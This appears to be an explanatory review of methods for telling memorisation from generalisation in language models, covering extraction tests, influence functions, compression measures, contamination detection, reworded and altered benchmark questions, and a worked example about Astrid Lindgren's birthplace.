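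Across 50 passages, the ratio correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71. Tiwari and colleagues then applied the test to two families of open models, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, 55–90% of the sequences that an extraction test would count as memorised were merely common by their measure. The 90% figure came from four-token continuations, mostly well-known names, which are much easier to predict than 50 tokens of text.

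Some of the published ratios are hard to believe. For example, the name of the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski has a ratio of 3.0 after "special prosecutor". If the name also passed the researchers' minimum probability of 1%, the model must have given it an average probability of at least 0.3% after unrelated passages.

A more basic problem is that a ratio can be high because the prefix makes the continuation predictable. A model that can add gives "95" a probability close to 1 after "36 + 59 =" and a low probability after a random passage. The ratio is therefore very large, although the model may have calculated the answer rather than memorised it. Even "John Doe" should be much more likely after a sentence about a crime than after a recipe. Comparing the prefix with similar ones, such as other sentences about unsolved murders, would be a fairer test than comparing it with random text.

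### Matching the frequencies in the training text

Distributional memorisation applies to a whole task instead of a single answer. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, found pairs of related phrases in questions and answers, then counted how often each pair appeared in the same training document:

P_data(y | x) = documents containing both x and y / occurrences of x

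They defined memorisation as the rank correlation between these figures and the model's probabilities for the same answers. Suppose P_data for four facts is 30%, 10%, 2% and 0.1%, and the model's probabilities are 90%, 60%, 70% and 5%. The two rankings differ only in that the second and third facts are swapped, so the correlation is 0.8.

For the Pythia models, the correlation between the model's probabilities and the frequencies of relevant phrase pairs in the training text was above 0.35 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It was not statistically significant on translation or GSM8K maths problems. The maths result is weak evidence about current models, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Translations still improved when more of the relevant pairs appeared in the training text, and larger models produced more pairs that appeared nowhere in it. This suggests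 that the extra data had improved a general skill.

If a model is more accurate on facts that appear more often in its training data, that is evidence of memorisation but not proof. Each repetition of a fact gives training another chance to strengthen it, so we should expect frequent facts to be easier to recall. However, a frequent topic also comes with more related examples, from which a model can learn a rule, so the higher accuracy could also reflect generalisation. Similarly, someone who has seen many sums has both memorised more of them and had more practice at adding.

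Frequent answers are also easier to guess. A model that has learned nothing about a French painter may still answer "Paris" when asked for the painter's birthplace, and it will often be right. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models recalled facts whose two parts never appeared together in the training text. The earlier study attributed this to such guesses and to transfer from related facts.

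*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorised sequences tended to be more frequent, but that models had also memorised some rare sequences and failed to memorise some frequent ones.

Retraining a model without some of its training text is a better test of whether that text causes recall than counting how often it appears. Sindlinger and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned fewer facts when researchers retrained them with names deleted or anonymised. Repetition therefore causes some recall, but a high count cannot show that repetition caused a particular answer.

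### Counting the bits a model has stored

A model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it, because a text with probability p needs only about −log₂ p bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this to measure what they call unintended memorisation. They compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge:

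memorised bits = −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x))

A text counts as memorised to the extent that the model compresses it better than a reference model does. One of the paper's examples is a training text that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits. A reference model that guesses every digit at random needs about 103 bits for the number. If the model under test needs only 3, it has memorised about 100 bits. But if the reference model can calculate powers of two and also needs 3 bits, the model under test has memorised nothing.

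The result therefore depends heavily on the reference model. If the reference is weak, answers that the model calculates are counted as memorised. A very knowledgeable reference causes memorised facts to be counted as general knowledge. For example, if it has also learned that Paris is the capital of France, that fact adds almost no memorised bits.

Training on random data avoids this problem, because there is no general knowledge to learn. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random tokens and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the roughly 7 terabytes of training text they cite for one such model. A large model therefore cannot have memorised most of its training text word for word. The number of bits per weight varies between models, and *How Large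 Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 in another family of small transformers.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. When the training set was large enough, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so generalisation could explain every successful extraction. This doesn't contradict the findings of Carlini and colleagues, whose sample contained many repeated passages.

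They conclude that models memorise individual examples until they run out of capacity and only then generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott found the reverse order in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (September 2026). They trained small transformers on strings from an invented grammar, so they could calculate exactly how well a model could predict the strings from the rules alone. Prediction using only the vocabulary would need 35.44 bits per string, and prediction using the full grammar would need 20.93. Any further reduction on strings from the training data had to come from memorisation.

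Early in training, the models improved equally on strings they had seen and new ones, as a model learning the grammar should. Later, the two larger models fell below 20.93 bits on the strings they had seen and became worse on new ones. These models went through their data many times, whereas Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data, so the two results may apply to different situations. But the grammar experiment shows that a model can start to generalise before its memory is full.

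### Tracing an answer to documents

Another approach starts from the answer and looks for the documents it came from, most directly by text search. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's reply and the model's full training data of trillions of tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per reply. A match shows that the words were available to the model, but not that the model used them. A search for exact words also misses paraphrases.

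Influence functions estimate how much a document contributed to an answer. During training, each document pushes the weights in the direction that makes its own text more probable. The program calculates this direction, called a gradient, for the document (g_d) and for the answer (g_a), and compares them:

influence = g_a · H⁻¹ g_d

The matrix H describes how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights. For a simple example that ignores H, suppose a model has two weights and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). A document with gradient (1, 1) has an influence of 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. A document with gradient (1, −2) has an influence of 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so the change it makes to the weights neither helps nor harms the answer.

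Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this method to two commercial models, the 7- and 35-billion-weight versions of Command R, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on replies to 40 factual and 40 maths questions per model, then looked for the answers in the top 500 documents. For the maths questions, they also counted answers to the separate steps if those answers together gave the full solution.

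| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Maths questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For maths questions, the influential documents tended to show a method. When the models had to calculate the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included the formula or a program for it in 16 of 20 questions for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many examples rather than retrieving stored solutions.

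The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the training data, so they may not have included rare documents that contained the solutions. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the sample did include documents with the answers to many of the individual steps, and those documents did not rank highly.

Influence methods may be less reliable when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-weight Qwen model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, an influence method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC, the method that Ruis and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%. A keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented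 names were distinctive.

Part of the trouble is that each token's usual gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. If a model is 99% sure of a token, that token counts for a hundredth as much as it otherwise would. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its most influential tokens alone. With these changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35–72 percentage points.

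This could have biased the comparison between facts and maths. A model that can multiply gives the 21 in "3 × 7 = 21" a probability close to 1, so a document containing that line would have hardly any measured influence, even if the model had learned the product from it. A document giving the year an obscure library opened would have more, because the year is harder to predict. The absence of answers from the high-ranking documents for maths questions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The presence of documents that explain a method is better evidence, because this bias does not explain why they ranked so high.

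In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested three influence methods by retraining. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact, to confirm where the model had learned it. On average, the documents that the methods ranked highest were relevant, but they did not always state the fact. A high influence score can help locate where a model learned a fact, but confirming it requires removing the text and retraining.

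### One fact and one sum

Two questions from Ruis and colleagues' experiment show how these measures can give conflicting results. The first is what year the Beinecke Library opened, and the second is what (7 − 4) × 7 equals. Nobody has applied all the measures to the same two answers, so the table gives the results we should expect for a model that answers both correctly.

| Measure | Year the library opened | (7 − 4) × 7 = 21 |
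|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Memorised if the model completes a training sentence that gives the year | Memorised if the sum is in the training text, even if the model calculates it |
| Counterfactual, removing one document | High if few documents give the year, near zero if many do | Near zero |
| Prior-aware | Memorised | Probably memorised, because "21" is unlikely after random text |
| Distributional, over many such questions | Probabilities follow frequencies | Little or no link |
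| Compression | Memorised, unless the reference model also knows the year | Not memorised, if the reference model can do arithmetic |
| Influence | Documents that give the year often rank highly | Documents that show similar calculations rank highly |

A model can only get the year from memory, so a measure that gives it a low score is missing some memorisation. Counterfactual memorisation misses facts that many documents repeat, and compression misses facts that the reference model has also learned.

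For the sum, extraction and the prior-aware test may both classify a calculated answer as memorised, because neither can distinguish a stored answer from one that the question makes predictable. The compression measure can, but only because the researchers chose a reference model that does arithmetic, and so in effect decided in advance that arithmetic counts as general knowledge.

Small sums are also a poor test, because a model can combine a stored entry with a calculation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its single-digit table. Memorising whole sums is less plausible with larger numbers, because there are 810 billion ways to add two six-digit numbers and writing them out would take several trillion tokens. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested Olmo-3 7B on sums with four and six digits and found few of them in the public data from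 the later stages of its training, but they could still have appeared in the much larger body of text from its initial training. To rule that out, researchers could delete every document containing any of a chosen set of six-digit sums and retrain the model. If it still solved those sums as often as other six-digit sums, it could not have been repeating their answers from the training data.

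## What can be inferred from a model's answers alone?

Developers of most leading models do not publish the training text, and outsiders cannot retrain Claude, GPT or Gemini with a chosen set of sums left out of the training data. They can only ask questions and compare the answers. This makes it hard to rule out contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. A model can score well on a contaminated test by reproducing memorised answers.

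### Has the model seen this text?

One way to test whether a model was trained on a passage is to hide a name in it and ask the model to supply the name. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, ran this test and three others on six models released in 2023 and 2024. They used passages from scientific papers published in 2020, which were probably in the training data, and from papers too recent to be in it. GPT-4o supplied the right name in 61% of the older passages and 50% of the newer ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64% and 60%. A capable model can often infer a missing name from the rest of the passage, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the passage was in its training data. None of the four tests distinguished older from newer passages much better than guessing.

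*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more sensitive test. A model predicts the next word of a passage, then predicts it again after reading similar passages from the same collection. The extra reading tends to help with new text but interfere with memorised text. With one small open model, the extra reading corrected ten predictions and spoiled one in a patent from 2025, but corrected two and spoiled eleven in a patent from the training data. Across 11 open models, a collection from the training data scored higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time.

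The test did not work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the passage. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, text they had probably read scored about the same as text from 2026. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, scored no higher than the new text on any of the five models. MMLU may still have been in their training data. Lau and colleagues explain that a strong model already predicts most text of this kind correctly, so the extra reading changes little.

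### Rewording the test

If a model relies on remembered wording, its score should fall when the wording changes. In March 2026, Reddy and Karmakar's *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested this with about 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that replaced important names with descriptions. "France" might become "the country whose capital is Paris". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

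| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The average fell by 7.0 percentage points with indirect reference. The paper's breakdown by subject gives a fall of 11.5 points for what should be the same answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-4o did better on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them or perhaps by chance, since there were only 100 questions.

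Accuracy fell most on law and ethics questions, by 19.8 points each. Reddy and Karmakar connect this to a web search that found 13.8% of a separate sample of MMLU questions at least partly online, along with the correct answer. But the high rate they cite to support the law result is for accounting questions. Indirect reference also adds a step, because the model has to identify what the description refers to, and this would make the questions harder even for a student who had never seen the test.

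They also showed each model MMLU questions with one wrong option missing, told it which option was right, and asked it to write the missing one. Knowing the subject gives a model no obvious way to find the exact wording of a wrong option. On average, the six models reproduced it exactly for 14.2% of questions and got at least half its words for 45.8%. When the researchers hid a word in the question instead, the models supplied it 47.4% of the time. Counting success on either task as a sign of memorisation, they flagged 72.5% of the questions.

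That figure is probably much too high. Reddy and Karmakar compare the hidden-word results with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, but the rest of a sentence often makes the missing word predictable. Wrong options can be predictable too. If the other three are 2, 4 and 8, the missing one may well be 16. A fair comparison would run the same test on newly written questions. Exact reproduction of a long, unusual wrong option is much better evidence of memorisation, although the model may still know the subject well enough to answer the question without relying on memory of it.

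DeepSeek-R1's results look like a measurement problem. The model produced at least half the words of a missing answer option 76.6% of the time but never reproduced one exactly, which Reddy and Karmakar interpret as memory for ideas rather than wording. But it answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. More likely, its replies contained extra text, which would prevent exact matches and could confuse the scoring.

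### Changing the answer

Changing a question's content is more informative than rewording it, because a model that repeats a remembered answer is then recognisably wrong. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used school maths problems in 11 languages. They tested three open models of different sizes and selected the problems that each model solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They then changed one number in each problem to change the answer, and checked how often the model still gave the original one. They also paraphrased the problems without changing the answer. The table shows percentages for two of the models.

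| Model and language | Old answer, no reasoning | Old answer, with reasoning | Paraphrase right, no reasoning | Paraphrase right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, English | 31 | 25 | 70 | 100 |
| 7B, Japanese | 51 | 32 | 64 | 90 |
| 32B, English | 32 | 20 | 81 | 99 |
| 32B, Japanese | 47 | 26 | 85 | 98 |

A model that only recalled answers would have given the old answer almost every time. The results fit a model that mostly calculates and sometimes recalls. These rates overstate recall, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. That could explain up to half of the 20% of old answers from the larger model reasoning in English. A model can also reach the old answer by miscalculating.

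The lower scores on paraphrases without reasoning are not clear evidence of memorised wording either. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten on average. It has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which would put the problem in the sample. If the researchers then repeated the test with the same wording, the model would again have only a 65% chance of passing.

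*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing the numbers in a problem also changes its mathematical constraints. For example, sharing 13 sweets among four children is harder than sharing 12. A wrong answer to the changed problem may therefore mean only that the problem got harder. It is more specific evidence of recall if the model repeats the answer to the original problem.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, reversed maths problems. If the original question asks for the total cost of four pens at £3 each, the reversed one gives the £12 total and asks for the price of a pen. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a school maths test fell from 52.1% to 41.4%, but Gemma 3 27B's score on a competition test rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. Reversing a problem can evidently make it easier, so the change in score alone is weak evidence about memorisation. The researchers also found cases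 where a model gave the original answer to the reversed problem.

Altered riddles produced a clearer pattern in newer models. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the departure day to Monday, which removes the trick. Across 30 such pairs, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions.

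To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to write the rest. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. General difficulty would not explain these opposite effects. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have reduced the errors.

### Moving away from familiar cases

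Researchers can also vary how far a problem is from anything a model is likely to have seen. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, did this with three sets of 500 chess positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. For the less familiar set, they played 20 random legal moves from the start of a game and discarded any position in the database. For the last set, they placed pieces on the board at random. The table shows how often two models, with reasoning at its lowest setting, proposed an illegal move or gave an answer the program could not read.

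| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| After random moves | 8.2 | 17.0 |
| Random placement | 51.6 | 72.0 |

A player who had fully mastered the rules of chess should not start breaking them on an unfamiliar board, because the rules are the same in every position. The models' rule-breaking on unfamiliar boards is therefore good evidence that their grasp of the rules depends partly on familiar patterns. Gemini's results are more reliable than Claude's, because unreadable answers account for nearly half of Claude's errors.

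The sets also differ in difficulty. In a random position, for example, the king may be in check, which makes most moves illegal. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate novelty from difficulty, and suggest testing rare positions that have the same pieces and number of legal moves as familiar ones.

They also tested GPT-5 with more reasoning. They measured how much each move worsened GPT-5's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. Reasoning reduced the average loss from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 in random ones. They suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the proportional improvement was smaller in random positions. But GPT-5 could hardly have memorised good moves for randomly generated positions, so the large improvement there suggests that reasoning also helps it apply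 the rules to new cases.

### New questions and unsolved problems

A question written after training ended cannot have been in the training data, but outsiders often cannot establish when training ended. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that they have to rely on the developer's stated date, which later training can make misleading. A model with web access can also look up the answer during the test. And a new question may ask about an old fact, which the model may have memorised even if it has never seen the question.

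Comparing a model's answers to old and new questions is informative only if the model can do the task at all. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked older open models to classify causal claims in medical abstracts. The models did no better on sentences from their training data than on newer ones. But with four categories to choose from, they were right at most about 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The result shows that a model can be trained on a sentence and still fail to classify it correctly, but scores that low reveal little about generalisation.

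Unsolved problems provide a stronger test. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had been open for decades. A model could not have recalled a proof that nobody had found. It could still have recalled definitions, methods and partial results, but it had to combine them in a new way. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) mentions a benchmark of unsolved scientific questions for the same reason. Researchers do need to check that no obscure paper already contained a solution, and a published proof can become training data for later models.

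These proofs are decisive evidence that language models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen, but they do not show that factual recall is independent of wording. A model can search for a proof by trying many approaches and checking each step, but it cannot deduce where an obscure lawyer studied. A model that proves a new theorem could therefore still give two different dates for the same event when the question is reworded.

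### Right for the wrong reason

A correct answer may come from neither a stored fact nor a sound method. The author Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, and a model could guess this from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method called PRISM to separate such cases. For prompts that ask for a fact, it distinguishes three kinds of answer:

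- **Guesswork:** the answer is of the right type, such as a country, but does not reliably reappear when the wording changes. The test of reliability is whether it is among the model's three most probable answers for at least five wordings.
- **Heuristics:** the answer is stable but comes from a cue, such as the sound of a name. To collect examples, the researchers used invented people, about whom the model cannot have memorised anything.
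- **Exact recall:** the answer is stable and correct, the subject is well known, and the researchers' filters find no obvious cue.

Earlier studies often treated every correct answer as recall. Researchers later examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and that others had used to study how it stores facts. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on heuristics, and that 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the facts.

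They then looked inside GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Only exact recall depended strongly on the middle perceptron layers at the last token of the subject's name, where the early account of recall had located facts. Guesses depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and heuristics didn't depend decisively on any single location. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's name reduced the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesses, but hardly changed it for heuristics. This may be because the heuristics set also included answers suggested by the prompt alone, such as "London" after "was born in".

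A small classifier trained on the tracing results identified the type of answer 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four types (the fourth was ordinary text). However, the recall examples involved well-known subjects and the heuristic examples involved invented ones, so some of the difference may reflect how familiar the names were. For Lindgren, a model could use both her name and a stored fact, so a test need not find a single source for the answer.

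### Checking the inference

Researchers often interpret a lower score after rewording as a sign of memorisation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that paraphrasing six popular tests significantly lowered the scores of 34 models but left their ranking fairly stable. This could happen if all the models had memorised the tests to a similar extent, or if the paraphrases were simply harder. Rewriting some new questions in the same way would help to separate these explanations:

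memorisation effect = drop on old questions − drop on new questions

If rewording lowers a model's score from 80% to 65% on old questions and from 60% to 50% on new ones, the estimated effect of memorisation is 15 − 10 = 5 points. The other ten points of the drop on old questions are probably due to the reworded text being harder. The comparison works only if the old and new questions are similar in subject and difficulty.

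A score that stays steady when tasks are altered can also mislead. In *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), Djiré, Barr and colleagues made small changes to programming tasks and measured how much the performance of eight code models fell. Performance fell unexpectedly little on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that researchers suspected of contamination. Djiré and colleagues see this as a sign of generalisation, but a model trained on many versions of a problem could also handle a new one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which training on altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean examples. The fall may also be small because a model already did badly on the original task.

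### One question, worked through

The question "In which country was Astrid Lindgren born?" is a poor test because her name suggests the answer. Asking for the town is better. The answer is Vimmerby, and a tester could investigate how a model arrives at it as follows, with web search switched off and each question in a separate conversation:

1. **Repeat the question.** Ask it 20 times and let the model say that it doesn't know. If the model names several Swedish towns, it is probably guessing.
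2. **Change the wording.** Ask for her birthplace in ten different ways, and have a person check that the meaning stays the same.
3. **Change the name.** Use her birth name, Astrid Ericsson, and then "the author of *Pippi Longstocking*". If the model fails, ask separately whether it knows that this is the same person.
4. **Change the task.** Use multiple-choice and true-or-false questions with close alternatives, such as the nearby towns of Västervik, Eksjö and Oskarshamn. As in SIFT, the Persian experiment, distant alternatives would make guessing too easy.
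5. **Change the language.** Try German, then Japanese, which also changes the script.
6. **Change the content.** Ask about Tove Jansson, an author with a Swedish name who was born in Helsinki. Then ask about an invented author, such as "Hedvig Sandlöv". The model should give a different answer for Jansson and decline to answer for Sandlöv.

One correct choice from four options is weak evidence, but a model that guesses independently on five such questions with different wrong options has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. The table shows how to interpret the main patterns.

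| Result | Best-supported explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Vimmerby" in every version, "Helsinki" for Jansson, no answer for Sandlöv | The model knows the fact and can use it across these changes | Whether it stores the fact once, and whether it learned it separately in each language |
| Right only in the original wording | Recall tied to that wording | Whether the other wordings are harder, which similar questions about other authors would show |
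| Right for "Lindgren" but not "Ericsson" | A missing or weak link between the names | Whether the model can retrieve the fact once a hint supplies the link |
| Right among options but not in an open question | Partial knowledge, or a fact that is hard to retrieve | How much comes from eliminating the other towns |
| Right in German but not Japanese | Poor transfer to Japanese | Whether the model failed to recognise the name, retrieve the town or write it in Japanese |
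| "Vimmerby" for Sandlöv too | A shortcut from Swedish authors to Vimmerby | Whether the model also knows the fact about Lindgren |

Changing a number in a maths problem is equivalent to asking about Jansson. If the model still gives the old answer, that suggests recall. The correct new answer suggests calculation, and a different wrong answer may only mean that the change made the problem harder.

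Lindgren is so famous that a leading model may well give the first pattern in the table. Like ECLeKTic's questions, a question about an obscure author whose biography exists in only one language would be a much stronger test.
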